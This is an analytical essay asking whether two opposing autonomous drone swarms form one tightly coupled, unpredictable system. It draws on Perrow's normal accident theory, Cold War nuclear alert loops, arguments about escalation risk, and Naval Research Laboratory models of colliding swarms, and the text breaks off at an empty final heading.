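# Swarm against swarm: do two opposing autonomous drone swarms form one tightly coupled system?

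## What a swarm-versus-swarm engagement is and what coupling means

In a swarm-versus-swarm engagement, two opposing groups of autonomous drones sense and react to each other. The first with real aircraft may have been the one held on 9 February 2017 at Camp Roberts, a National Guard base in California, where ten small foam-winged planes faced eight of the same make running different software. According to Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* (2017), people sent only high-level commands, and a computer on the ground worked out which planes would have been in a position to attack. The Naval Postgraduate School, which flew one of the swarms, won one match, tied one and lost one.

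Some analysts, including Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, argue that two swarms fighting each other become one fast, tightly coupled system whose behavior neither side's designers can foresee. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) cites the concern that interactions between several swarms make unpredictable events more likely, and so make an armed conflict more likely to escalate. Whether two opposing swarms do form one system depends a good deal on what "swarm" and "coupled" mean, and people use both words loosely.

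### What counts as a swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate among themselves while people give only high-level commands. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains that nobody can steer every robot in a large group, and that trying to would defeat the purpose. So a commander orders the whole group to search an area or guard a perimeter, and algorithms handle the spacing, flight paths and division of tasks. Depending on the design, the robots may follow a leader, vote, or bid for tasks as in an auction. JAPCC's *Defining the Swarm*, from a NATO-accredited air power centre, describes software that may not allow a person to control an individual drone.

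Journalists often use the word "swarm" more loosely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy that media reports called a swarm, although people were flying the aircraft by remote control. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the 2025 drone attack on Russian bomber bases, is harder to classify. Ukrainian operators also flew those drones remotely, but when a signal lagged or failed, the drone's own software took over, matched its camera picture to a bomber and struck. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* puts the threshold for swarming at roughly this level of autonomy. But that description doesn't include any coordination between the drones, and without it "swarm" means only a large number of autonomous weapons.

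Drone light shows fail the definition above for a different reason. The drones follow a script, so they have nothing to work out among themselves. *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Bates and Quick, 2025) also excludes light shows.

An engagement can test whether two swarms are tightly coupled only if the swarms react quickly to each other. The definition therefore excludes piloted drones, which react only as fast as their pilots, and scripted formations, which can move fast but don't respond to the enemy.

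Bates and Quick define a swarm much more strictly. They also rule out groups that follow a leader drone and groups of a hundred that answer to one operator. They require a distributed system in which the drones share a picture of the situation and decide jointly, so that no single loss can break it. By August 2025 they had seen "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere". Bates runs a company that licenses software of this kind, so she has a commercial interest in a definition that excludes rival products. The stricter definition also concerns whether a group can survive jamming or the loss of its leader, which is a different question from coupling. A group with a leader can still react to an enemy at machine speed. The Camp Roberts aircraft chose their own leaders according to which was best placed to engage, and it would be odd to exclude the clearest live case for that reason.

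Definitions also differ on size. The Australian Defence Glossary, quoted in the Australian Army's *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems*, describes a swarm as a "large mass of autonomous systems". Ten planes would hardly qualify, but two groups of ten can still react to each other. A definition should not settle in advance whether larger numbers make a battle harder to foresee, because that has to be determined from evidence.

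### Perrow's two dimensions

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow sorts systems along two dimensions. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. Such systems tend to have parts close together, feedback loops, controls that interact, and operators who must infer the system's state from indirect readings. Perrow calls the opposite "linear". On an assembly line, for example, a breakdown in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. *Tight coupling* means that there is so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. Steps cannot be delayed and must follow a fixed order, and substitutes exist only where a designer put them.

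A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when part of it fails, the cause is easy to understand but the damage is very hard to contain. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Unexpected interactions happen all the time, but a substitute can cover for an absent teacher, and a dean can retract a bad decision.

Perrow's theory is that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, will eventually interact in a way no designer foresaw, defeat the safeguards and cascade. He calls the result a *normal accident* because it is inevitable, though it may be very rare.

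Perrow's model case is the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped, and within two seconds the turbine shut down. As designed, a relief valve opened when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and eight seconds in, the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. At 13 seconds the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the panel showed only that the power that had opened the valve was off, so the operators assumed the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and over half the core melted. Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and any one of which the operators could easily have handled on its own.

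The equipment failed within 13 seconds, but the valve stayed open for more than two hours. The operators had plenty of time but did not understand what was happening.

Perrow's chart of the two dimensions has separate entries for "military adventures" and "military early warning". Adventures seem to belong with universities, which are complex but loosely coupled, and early warning with nuclear plants, which are complex and tightly coupled. *Organizational Systems Theory and Command and Control Concepts* (Shoults, 2013), a student paper at the US Army War College, redraws the chart and spreads military operations over all four cells. It classes a raid as tight and linear, humanitarian aid as loose and linear, and counterinsurgency as loose and complex. Its example of a tight and complex operation is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that Soviet leaders took for preparation of a nuclear strike.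 Shoults concedes that people could argue indefinitely about the exact placements, and that one campaign can sit in different cells at different levels of command. Knowing that a fight between swarms is military therefore does little to place it on the chart, and we have to examine its features.

Two swarms at close quarters seem clearly complex, because they have feedback loops and parts close together, and in combat each side would know the other only through its sensors. Whether they are tightly coupled is less clear. A dogfight allows no delays, which is a mark of tight coupling. But its steps have no fixed order, and when one drone falls, another can take over its task. This capacity for substitution is much of the reason for building a swarm. Each swarm may therefore have considerable slack inside it, even if there is no slack in the system the two swarms form together.

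The theory also needs extending to cover a battle. Perrow's accidents begin with failures, whereas two swarms could surprise their designers even if every component worked as intended. Everyone at a power plant wants to avoid a meltdown, but each side in a battle is trying to destroy the other's aircraft, so the equivalent of an accident would have to be something neither side wanted, such as a skirmish that grows into a war.

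Whether accidents in such systems are inevitable is also disputed. A rival school studies "high reliability organizations", and its best examples are the US Navy's nuclear carriers and submarines, whose crews have kept excellent safety records with complex and interdependent machinery. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, criticizes both schools for looking only at what happens once a system is in service. One of its examples is the Patriot battery that failed to intercept the Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the last days of the Gulf War. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but the cause was a timing error that specialists already knew about and had written a patch for. An accident in a complex, tightly coupled system is therefore not necessarily a normal accident, and this will also be true of accidents between two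 swarms.

### The other meaning of coupling

Physicists use "coupling" to mean *interaction strength*, or how strongly the agents in a mathematical model of moving groups push or pull one another. Suppose each drone's acceleration is the sum of a part due to its own side and λ times the push or pull of the enemy's drones. When λ is zero, the two swarms fly past each other unaffected, and when it is large, each sharply bends the other's path. Perrow's tight coupling concerns slack, meaning whether someone has the time and the means to stop a disturbance before it spreads. A model of this sort has no people in it, so we cannot learn from λ whether a person could have stepped in.

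Two swarms can interact strongly without being tightly coupled, and the reverse is also possible. If two swarms react strongly to each other's every move but a referee can freeze the match at any moment, the interaction is strong and the coupling, in Perrow's sense, is loose. At Camp Roberts, for example, a safety pilot stood by to take over any aircraft. If two swarms instead patrol opposite sides of a border and hardly affect each other's flight paths, their interaction strength is close to zero on an ordinary day. But if each will return fire at once without asking anyone, the coupling is still tight. There is no slack, and one stray shot could set off an exchange that nobody has time to stop.

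The literature does not always distinguish strong interaction from tight coupling. Hälterlein describes complexity scientists as speaking of parts "coupled in a non-linear way", which concerns how the parts connect, not how much slack there is. In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow wrote of parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as though the two were one property, though his later chart separates them. Showing that two swarms interact strongly does not by itself show that nobody could stop them.

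### Three questions for the evidence

Three questions apply to every kind of evidence on the subject, from equations to combat.

Swarms A and B form a closed loop only if A's action changes what B does and that change alters what A does next. Bates and Quick imagine a battle between 500 drones flying scripted formations and 500 that assess the situation together and share out targets. The scripted formations would stay the same whatever the other side did, so influence would run mostly one way, apart from each scripted drone's choice of a nearby target. Researchers can test for a loop in a simulation by replacing one swarm with a recording of its movements from an earlier battle. If the results come out much the same, that swarm was not reacting to its opponent in any way that mattered.

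The loop between the two swarms may run faster than people can intervene. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes a machine that waits for a person's approval after each task (a human "in the loop") from one that carries on unless a supervisor halts it ("on the loop") and one that nobody can halt in time ("out of the loop"). Even a supervisor can intervene only after a delay, because the signal takes time to travel and the person needs time to notice that something is wrong and work out what to do. The Three Mile Island accident shows how long it can take to notice a problem. The loop's speed should therefore be compared with the whole delay, which may be far longer than the time it takes to press a button.

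Scharre argues that control over an autonomous system depends on predicting how it will behave and correcting it when it misbehaves, so being able to forecast the result of an engagement matters most when intervention would come too late. The word "unpredictable" covers three different conditions.

The mildest form of unpredictability is not knowing who will win. That is true of any battle, so it gives no special reason to fear swarms.

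Not knowing the odds is worse than not knowing the exact course of events, because a commander who cannot say whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in a thousand cannot weigh the risk. A win, a tie and a loss at Camp Roberts are too few results to give more than a very rough estimate of the odds, though several hundred simulated matches might narrow it. It may be possible to predict the odds even when nobody can predict the exact course of events. Stuart Kauffman, a leading complexity scientist, holds that there is order beneath apparent chaos, and Hälterlein describes the laws of such order as probabilistic.

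The worst kind of uncertainty is not knowing which behaviours are possible, because people cannot assign a probability to an event they have not thought of. If swarm-versus-swarm engagements are special, it must be because people cannot know the probabilities or cannot list the possible behaviours.

Even then, the battle might be hard to forecast for reasons other than the pairing of two swarms. Military secrecy normally keeps each side from having the other's software, but someone with both programs could simulate the battle many times and count the outcomes. A single swarm is also hard to forecast. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for predicting what a group will do from the rules each robot follows. For the claim to hold in an interesting form, two swarms together would have to be harder to forecast than either alone, even for someone with both sides' code.

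## The argument that two opposing forces become one system

The idea that two enemies can form one system is older than drone swarms. Late in the Cold War, the Yale political scientist Paul Bracken argued in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that warning systems had joined the American and Soviet arsenals, "in certain respects", into "a single gigantic nuclear system". He meant that even without shared machinery, an alert on one side could set off an alert on the other, because each watched the other so closely and reacted so quickly.

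### How two nuclear forces could drive each other

Bracken first describes each side separately. Over about 25 years, both had tied their warning sensors to the command of their weapons, so a small fault could have effects thousands of miles away. In 1980 the failure of a 46-cent computer chip caused the American warning system to falsely report a submarine missile attack. Crews readied about a hundred B-52 bombers for takeoff, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off from Hawaii.

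One side does something that might be threatening, and the other side's sensors detect it almost immediately. Its commanders cannot tell what the action means, and a wrong guess could be disastrous, so they take a precaution, such as moving their bombers. The first side's sensors detect the precaution, which can look just like preparation for an attack. That side then takes a precaution of its own, and the alert may spread from submarines to aircraft and land-based missiles. Each side can also monitor the other's warning system, so the two systems may react to each other in ways nobody planned.

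In Bracken's example, from April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. From there they could have struck bomber bases, command centers or Washington with very little warning. The US Navy tracked them with its underwater listening network. To show that it knew where they were, the United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed aircraft to other airfields. The Soviet Union apparently noticed almost at once, probably by satellite, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions.

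That was a closed loop, but it calmed things down. Bracken attributes this to peacetime conditions, in which each side could see how limited the other's response was. American bombers were moving, but the American submarines in port were not. He thinks that in a crisis the same dispersal might have looked like preparation for a strike, though the 1978 episode does not test this.

American commands dealt safely with some 1,500 false alarms between 1979 and 1982, and he believed that added checks had made war from a single failure much less likely than it had been 25 years earlier. He worried about several alarms at once during a crisis, when going on alert removes some of those checks. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there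 and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. Together the reports looked like the start of a war, but the jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise.

Bracken's other model is the summer of 1914, when one European army's mobilization prompted the next army to mobilize. "Everything functioned the way it was supposed to", he writes, so this catastrophe, unlike Perrow's accidents, did not need a failure to start it.

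### The same loop at machine speed

The physicist Altmann and the political scientist Sauer apply this reasoning to swarms in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and in the article they argue for a ban on autonomous weapons.

They imagine a severe political crisis in which two hostile swarms are deployed close together. The software on each side has a split second to react to signs of an attack, by evading or perhaps by shooting first. During the Cold War, a missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours, which left time to check whether an alarm was false. Here there would be no such time. Their argument has five premises:

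1. Remote control is slow, because signals can take up to a few seconds and human deliberation can take minutes. A side that waits for its people may lose, so militaries will leave the reactions to software. This supports the claim that the loop would run faster than people can intervene.
2. Each swarm might expect to be destroyed if the other struck first. This explains why the software might shoot at the first sign of an attack instead of waiting for confirmation.
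3. Some of those signs will be false, such as sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, a malfunction or a sudden move by the other swarm. This explains how shooting could start although neither government had ordered it.
4. The two sides cannot test the encounter beforehand, and nobody can work out every possible outcome. This supports the claim that the interaction would be unpredictable.
5. No authority stands above states to enforce a halt. This supports the claim that the fighting could grow into a war, or into a worse one.

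Sun glint can start a reaction between two swarms, but the reaction continues only because each swarm responds to the other's sudden moves. Suppose swarm A mistakes a glint for a launch and scatters. Swarm B's software classifies the scattering as the start of an attack and sends its drones into firing positions. Swarm A now detects movements that do look like an attack, although both swarms have followed their planners' instructions, as both sides did in 1914.

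A rough calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose swarm A answers any threatening move with one *a* times as strong, and swarm B answers with one *b* times as strong. Each full round then multiplies the threat by *ab*, so the threat shrinks if *ab* is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1. If *ab* is 1.1, each round adds 10 percent. If a round takes a day and leaders need a day to step in, the threat has grown by 10 percent when they do. If a round takes a tenth of a second and a supervisor needs ten seconds, the swarms complete 100 rounds first, which multiplies the threat by 1.1 to the power of 100, or nearly 14,000. Real swarms would run out of drones long before that, so the escalation would be over before the supervisor could step in.

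Speed alone does not make a loop dangerous, though, because a faster loop just settles sooner if *ab* is less than 1. Altmann and Sauer give the fear of losing the swarm to a first strike as a reason to expect growth, but they do not show how strong that effect would be. As evidence, they cite cases outside war in which pricing and trading algorithms have driven each other to absurd results.

### What an enemy adds

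Scharre argues that having an enemy makes accidents more likely because each side knows less about what is going on, both are in a hurry, and either may hack the other's software or feed false data to its sensors. Rivals are also unlikely to share their algorithms, so neither can run the two programs together to see what happens.

A military cannot solve this by making its swarm predictable, because an enemy who can predict the swarm can exploit it. Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking". Suppose a swarm always opens fire when rival drones come within 200 meters. An enemy who has noticed the rule can send a few cheap drones inside that distance and make the swarm's owner look like the aggressor. The owner therefore has a reason to keep the rule secret or vary it, which makes the encounter harder for the other side to forecast.

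Scharre also points out that war has no arbiter who can call "time out". Talking to the enemy may not help either. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, and he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. Scharre observes that if the Soviets had used their hotline to ask the Americans whether they had fired, the Americans would have said no either way, so the Soviets would have learned nothing. A government whose swarm had fired by mistake would face the same difficulty, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also say it was a mistake.

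### Do countless outcomes mean unknown odds?

The odds of an event can sometimes be estimated even when it is impossible to work out every outcome. Altmann and Sauer infer from that impossibility that the interaction would be unpredictable, but this follows only for the exact course of events. A pack of cards can fall in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, too many to list, yet the chance that the top card is an ace is exactly 1 in 13. Likewise, if someone with both swarms' software simulated 1,000 independent encounters and shooting never broke out, we could be about 95 percent confident that it would break out in fewer than 0.3 percent of encounters under those conditions.

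The figure would hold only for one version of each program and for the kinds of weather and sensor fault that the simulation included. It would not account for faults that nobody had thought to include. A commander also normally has only one of the two programs. He can test his swarm against a range of imagined opponents, but the real one may not be among them, and its owner may change its software the next day.

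Scharre's point about secrecy is a better argument that the odds are unknown than the number of possible outcomes is. But it concerns what each side knows, so it would apply to any two air forces that keep their tactics secret. To show that swarms are special, one would have to show that small hidden differences in software lead to large differences in how an encounter ends. Neither Scharre nor Altmann and Sauer do this, and it would take models and experiments to find out.

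### Can a swarm afford to wait?

Bracken's own account provides an objection to treating swarms like nuclear forces. He writes that conventional armies survived because they were loosely coupled, so a commander could sacrifice part of the force to save the rest. Nuclear forces could not do this, because a single submarine might destroy much of the other side's bomber fleet or kill its leaders. Each side therefore had to treat every small threat as urgent.

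A swarm looks more like an army in that it can lose some of its units and keep fighting. Altmann and Sauer describe small drones as cheap and disposable, and swarms as resilient, which seems at odds with the idea that a swarm must shoot first or be lost. A commander who can accept losing twenty drones can program the rest to wait for orders after the enemy strikes first.

There are two replies. The first draws on Scharre's point that weapons of the same type can share a flaw, so that many fail at once. Spare drones can replace a few losses, but they don't help if every drone mistakes the same glint for a rocket. The second concerns what the swarms threaten. Altmann and Sauer expect that swarms could attack nuclear launchers, command systems and antennas. A government could accept losing some drones, but not the ones protecting its missiles. In that case the pressure to act at once comes from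 the threat to those targets, and Bracken's nuclear reasoning applies after all. It applies much less to two swarms contesting farmland.

### The need for autonomy on both sides

Altmann and Sauer concede that their mechanism would not work against an enemy without autonomous weapons. A swarm and a piloted force can still react to each other, as submarines and bombers did in 1978, but the speed of the human responses limits how fast the loop can run.

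Probably no two enemies meet this condition yet. Bates and Quick, who define swarms strictly, had seen no true swarm anywhere by August 2025. But two enemies may soon meet the condition. The analyst Samuel Bendett, quoted in The Cipher Brief, says both Russians and Ukrainians are "really busy trying to develop swarm technologies". Altmann and Sauer expect other countries to follow quickly once a leading power deploys autonomous weapons, because autonomy is mostly software, which is easy to copy or steal.

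The condition might also hold without a second swarm. Some air defenses can already fire without a human decision, because missiles and mortar shells arrive too fast for people to react. A swarm that attacked one of these defenses would face an opponent that reacted at machine speed. If the argument is right, it applies to any two fast automatic forces, not only to swarms.

### Human control before the battle

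In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report for the American research organization CNA, Larry Lewis (2018) concluded that the dangers people most commonly fear from AI in war pose a "low" real risk. His main reason is that a weapon never acts on its own. People test it, train its operators, write the rules of engagement, plan the mission and choose the targets, and at each stage they can limit what it might do. In Afghanistan, coalition forces reduced the civilian casualties they caused partly by moving decisions from combat to the planning stage.

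Governments could likewise keep their swarms well away from a rival's, or forbid them to fire first. This challenges Altmann and Sauer, whose scenario begins with two swarms already close together and free to shoot. People would have to make several bad decisions before the swarms reached that point.

But Lewis's verdict covers only the fears that AI would destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody would be accountable for them and that they could not tell soldiers from civilians. He did not examine a fight between two swarms. One danger he does take seriously is "inadvertent actions leading to escalation between States", which he thinks is more likely when autonomous systems have fewer chances to communicate. He also warns that a system that learns may no longer match the version its makers tested.

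The Afghan example has limits too. Analysts there studied several hundred incidents to find out what was going wrong, but nobody has that many swarm battles to study. Coalition commanders also controlled the forces whose conduct they wanted to change, whereas in a standoff between swarms, each government controls only its own. If one government keeps its distance, the other can still close the gap.

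### Accidents with ordinary causes

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* argues that many military accidents blamed on complexity happen because contractors write the software to a fixed specification and its users can comment only when it is too late to change much.

In July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew had reported that the plane was descending toward them when it was climbing. Years earlier, an engineer with combat experience had argued furiously with his boss for a display that would show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. The ship had no such display, so the crew had to compare readings and calculate the change themselves during a fight. In 2003, a Patriot battery in the Iraq War mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radar missile and killed both crew members. Testers had already found that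 the Patriot could misidentify aircraft this way, but nobody had fixed the problem.

If swarms follow this pattern, their first serious accidents will come from flaws that someone on one side already knew about. Calling those accidents unforeseeable would excuse the people who ignored the warnings.

Ding grants, however, that one of the cases, also from 2003, fits Perrow's theory best. A Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18C and killed its pilot. Several Patriot radars had been operating close together, and when they followed the same aircraft, their pulses combined to produce the track of a missile that did not exist. Ding also grants that developers would have found this problem hard to discover in advance. This case is the most like a meeting of two swarms, because the fault arose between units rather than inside one. The radars belonged to the same army and came from the same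 maker, and two swarms built by enemies would have had even less chance of being tested together.

All of Ding's cases are American, and none had autonomous systems on both sides, so they cannot show that such encounters would be safe. His remedy is to involve users early and revise the software often. This would remove many flaws from a single swarm, but its developers cannot work with the enemy's engineers on how the two swarms interact. The two explanations are also compatible, since Ding says that bad procurement can leave a military with a complex and tightly coupled system.

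Anthony King (2024) argues in *Robot Wars* that scholars overestimate what autonomous swarms can do and underestimate how much they depend on other weapons. If he is right, a fight between swarms could spread only as fast as the slower forces around it, which would give people time to step in, though not in the first few seconds.

### From a drone fight to a nuclear crisis

The serious fear about a runaway fight between swarms is that it would spread, since losing only drones would be expensive but hardly catastrophic. In *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, James Johnson (2020) argues that swarms will make nuclear-armed powers more likely to face a choice between using their weapons and losing them, and that unreliable and unverified weapons will add to the danger. In a companion article, *Artificial Intelligence*, he warns that mixing nuclear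 with conventional forces makes unintended escalation more likely. If the two share bases or command systems, for instance, an attack on one may look like an attack on the other.

Bracken began with nuclear forces, where the debate is still open. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, sees logical arguments on both sides and not enough evidence to choose between them. His paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), is about AI and nuclear stability in general, not about swarms.

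He takes the danger of speed seriously, because leaders who expect to lose a conventional war before they have time to think may adopt riskier nuclear plans, such as launching as soon as they receive a warning. But he also argues that pessimists often assume militaries will act against their own interests. "Militaries want their systems to work", he writes, and they also want to keep control of them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. If both countries kept to that agreement, a drone fight between them could not become a nuclear war without a human decision.

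Both governments could test their swarms thoroughly and find that they worked, as the mobilization plans of 1914 did. Those tests would be more reassuring about each side's forces than about how the two would behave together.

A human decision does not guarantee a pause for thought either. In *Promise or peril?*, McCauley (2026) argues that AI tools that advise commanders could change the thresholds of war, with serious risks of escalation. Horowitz cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it had missed, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable information contradicted it. Petrov did not trust the machine, but a future officer in his position might.

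Horowitz treats normal accident theory as an assumption that affects how people judge the risk, and does not try to settle whether it is correct. People who think luck prevented an accidental nuclear war will regard any added complexity as dangerous, while those who credit planning and training will think the risk manageable. He predicts that the danger will be lower the more confident a country is that it could strike back after a nuclear attack, because it will have less reason to take risks with AI. By the same logic, a given drone fight would be more dangerous between countries that feared for their nuclear forces.

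He also expects militaries to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about the right amount as they gain experience. The period of too much trust is the most dangerous. With opposing swarms it could last a long time, because lessons from fighting one enemy's software may not apply to the next enemy, or to the same enemy after an update.

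## Mathematical models of two swarms that meet

Since at least 2018, physicists at the US Naval Research Laboratory have studied what happens when two swarms fly into each other. With partners at the US Naval Academy and the University of Pennsylvania, they write an equation for every drone on both sides and simulate the motion on a computer. Altmann and Sauer argue in words that two swarms would form one unpredictable system. The equations make it possible to check both whether the swarms form one system and whether it is unpredictable. The drones in the models have no weapons and can only steer toward or away from one another.

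### The rule each drone follows

The laboratory's standard model gives every drone the same equation of motion:

**a**ᵢ = (α − β|**v**ᵢ|²) **v**ᵢ − λ Σⱼ ∇ᵢ*U*(*r*ᵢⱼ)

The left side is the acceleration of drone *i*. The first term on the right depends only on the drone's own velocity, **v**ᵢ. The constant α sets a thrust in the drone's direction of motion, and β sets a drag that grows quickly with speed. Together they make a slow drone speed up and a fast one slow down until thrust and drag balance at a speed of √(α/β), which is the same in every direction.

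The second term adds up the pushes and pulls from all the other drones, where *r*ᵢⱼ is the distance to drone *j*. They are not physical forces. A "pull" stands for software that steers a drone toward a neighbour it has sensed. Their size comes from the Morse potential, a formula that physicists borrowed from the study of molecules:

*U*(*r*) = *C* e^(−*r*/*l*) − e^(−*r*)

The symbol ∇ᵢ means the slope of *U*, and each drone accelerates down that slope. The first term is repulsion, with strength *C* and range *l*. The second is attraction, whose strength and range both equal 1, so distances are in units of the attraction range. With *C* = 10/9 and *l* = 0.75, two drones repel each other when closer than about 1.18 units and attract each other when farther apart. Both forces fade quickly with distance.

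The interaction strength λ multiplies the whole sum, so raising it to increase the attraction between the two swarms also increases the attraction within each swarm. λ is not the same as tight coupling in Perrow's sense.

The equation has no term that identifies a drone as an enemy. The two swarms start far apart and fly toward each other, and in the simplest runs they differ only in starting position and direction.

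### Scattering, merging and milling

A collision can end in three ways. The swarms may scatter, flying on as separate flocks with altered courses. They may merge into one flock that travels in a new direction. Or they may mill, with drones from both sides circling a common, stationary centre. *Interacting Swarm Sensing and Stabilization* (Schwartz, Edwards and Hindes, 2021) describes milling as one swarm capturing another, because a swarm that was travelling has stopped.

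Researchers can tell the results apart by the polarization, which is the magnitude of the sum of the velocities divided by the sum of the speeds. It is close to 1 if the drones fly the same way and close to 0 in a mill, where the velocities cancel out. The measure can mislead after a head-on meeting, because two equal swarms that pass through each other and fly off in opposite directions also score near 0.

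Armbruster, Martin and Thatcher, in *Elastic and Inelastic Collisions of Swarms*, had already treated such meetings much as physicists treat the scattering of particles. Kolon and Schwartz (2018), in *The Dynamics of Interacting Swarms*, used their values for α, β, *C* and *l* and simulated 400 collisions between two flocks of 25, varying λ and the angle at which the flocks met. At low λ the flocks scattered unless they were already flying almost side by side. At intermediate values they tended to merge, and at high values they milled. The outcome was unsettled in a band of values between merging and milling.

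Kolon and Schwartz then added a delay, so that each drone reacted to where the others had been a moment earlier. Real drones have such a delay because sensing and steering take time. With a delay of 0.2 time units, the flocks almost never merged, even though a cruising drone covers only about 0.09 distance units in that time, less than a tenth of the attraction range. Forecasting a collision therefore requires knowing how quickly both sides react, as well as the rules they follow.

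The equations do not fix a scale, so durations in seconds depend on the values we assume. If the attraction reaches 50 metres and the drones cruise at 20 metres per second, one time unit is about 1.1 seconds, and the delay that nearly eliminated merging is about 0.2 seconds. Kolon and Schwartz let the motion settle for roughly 100 time units, which would be nearly two minutes, long enough for an alert supervisor to intervene. If the attraction reached only 5 metres, the same process would take about 11 seconds. So we can't tell from these models whether the loop runs faster than people can intervene, because that depends on the ranges and speeds of actual drones.

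### A worked example

*Critical transition for colliding swarms* (Hindes, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) examines swarms that approach each other on nearly opposite courses. Its main example uses α = 1, β = 5, *C* = 10/9, *l* = 0.75 and *N* = 100 drones in total, with 50 in each swarm. The cruising speed is √(1/5), or about 0.45.

The swarms start 100 distance units apart and fly along parallel lines. The gap between the lines, Δ*y*, is the distance by which the swarms would miss each other if neither reacted. Hindes and colleagues simulated about 15,000 collisions, varying λ from 0.01 to 0.35 and Δ*y* from 0 to 7.5. For each collision, they recorded whether the centres of the two swarms came to rest, kept separating or moved off together.

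Milling first became possible at a λ of about 0.13, and only if the gap between the swarms' paths was right. A head-on collision needed a λ of about 0.19, and swarms on lines 7 units apart needed about 0.35. Swarms that pass slightly to one side of each other can form a mill more easily than swarms that meet head-on, probably because they already have some of the turning motion that a mill requires. Merged flocks were rare on these courses and became rarer as the number of drones grew.

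At the threshold, the swarms first circle each other with their formations almost intact. Each then stretches out along the direction of turning, and they slowly blend until drones from both sides fill the mill evenly.

This is a closed loop. If a recording of one swarm's flight through empty air replaced that swarm, the recorded drones would fly straight on and no mill with a fixed centre could form. Strictly speaking, the swarms are one system at any λ above zero, because each drone's equation contains the positions of the other swarm's drones. But swarms that scatter soon move out of range, and the connection fades. Above the threshold they can stay bound indefinitely, and it then makes little sense to describe the motion of one without the other.

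### Predicting the threshold with two discs

Tracking 100 drones takes 400 numbers, because each drone has a position and a velocity in two dimensions. Hindes and colleagues reduced these to eight numbers by treating each swarm as a rigid disc.

The model assumes that the drones fill the disc evenly. The disc's radius is the one at which the net force on a drone at the edge is zero. At the centre, the pushes and pulls from a drone's own side cancel because those drones surround it evenly, which leaves only the pull of the other swarm.

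Next they look for an orbit in which the two discs sit on opposite sides of a circle of radius *A*, both moving at the cruising speed *v*. Anything that moves in a circle needs an inward acceleration of *v*²/*A*. The other swarm has *N*/2 drones, so it supplies λ(*N*/2)*E*(*A*), where *E*(*A*) is the average inward pull per drone, before multiplying by λ. If we set the two equal and rearrange, we get

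2*v*²/(λ*N*) = *A* × *E*(*A*)

The right side depends only on the force law and the radius. It rises to a peak at a moderate radius, then falls toward zero at large radii because the attraction between the discs weakens. If the left side is higher than the peak, no orbit exists and the swarms cannot form a mill. Raising λ lowers the left side, and the threshold is the λ at which the left side equals the peak. Above the threshold there are two orbits, one stable and one unstable. The appearance of such a pair is called a saddle-node bifurcation.

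The height of the peak doesn't change with speed or the number of drones, so the threshold is proportional to *v*²/*N*. In the worked example, doubling the cruising speed of both swarms would raise the threshold from 0.13 to about 0.52, while doubling the number of drones would lower it to about 0.065. Hindes and colleagues compare this to escape velocity, the speed a rocket needs to get away from a planet. Larger swarms are harder to escape from because more drones pull on each one.

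The disc method's forecasts agreed well with simulations throughout the range of 10 to 100 drones, and the method still worked when 40 drones met 60.

### Why the full map still needs simulation

The disc method shows whether an orbit exists, but not whether two particular swarms will enter it. At a λ of 0.16, for example, a mill is possible, but a head-on collision still ends in scattering. The starting conditions that lead to a given result are called its basin of attraction. For a system with hundreds of variables, the only way to find the basin is generally to run the simulation from many different starts. Hindes and colleagues are not sure that anyone could derive the full map from starting conditions to results without simulation, even for two drones. Their formula for the two-drone threshold is exact, however, and gives 5.473, against 5.476 in simulation.

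In a real encounter, wind and sensor errors would partly determine the gap between the swarms. An analyst could still estimate the odds of a mill by simulating many random gaps. Below the threshold, no gap allows a mill, so the analyst wouldn't need the odds. Hindes and colleagues think that noise could therefore make the threshold more useful.

Noise can also act after the swarms have met. Schwartz and colleagues warn that even a small amount may push them from one lasting state into another. Estimating the odds would therefore require simulations with realistic noise throughout, and the laboratory's published threshold leaves noise out.

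### When the mill becomes chaotic

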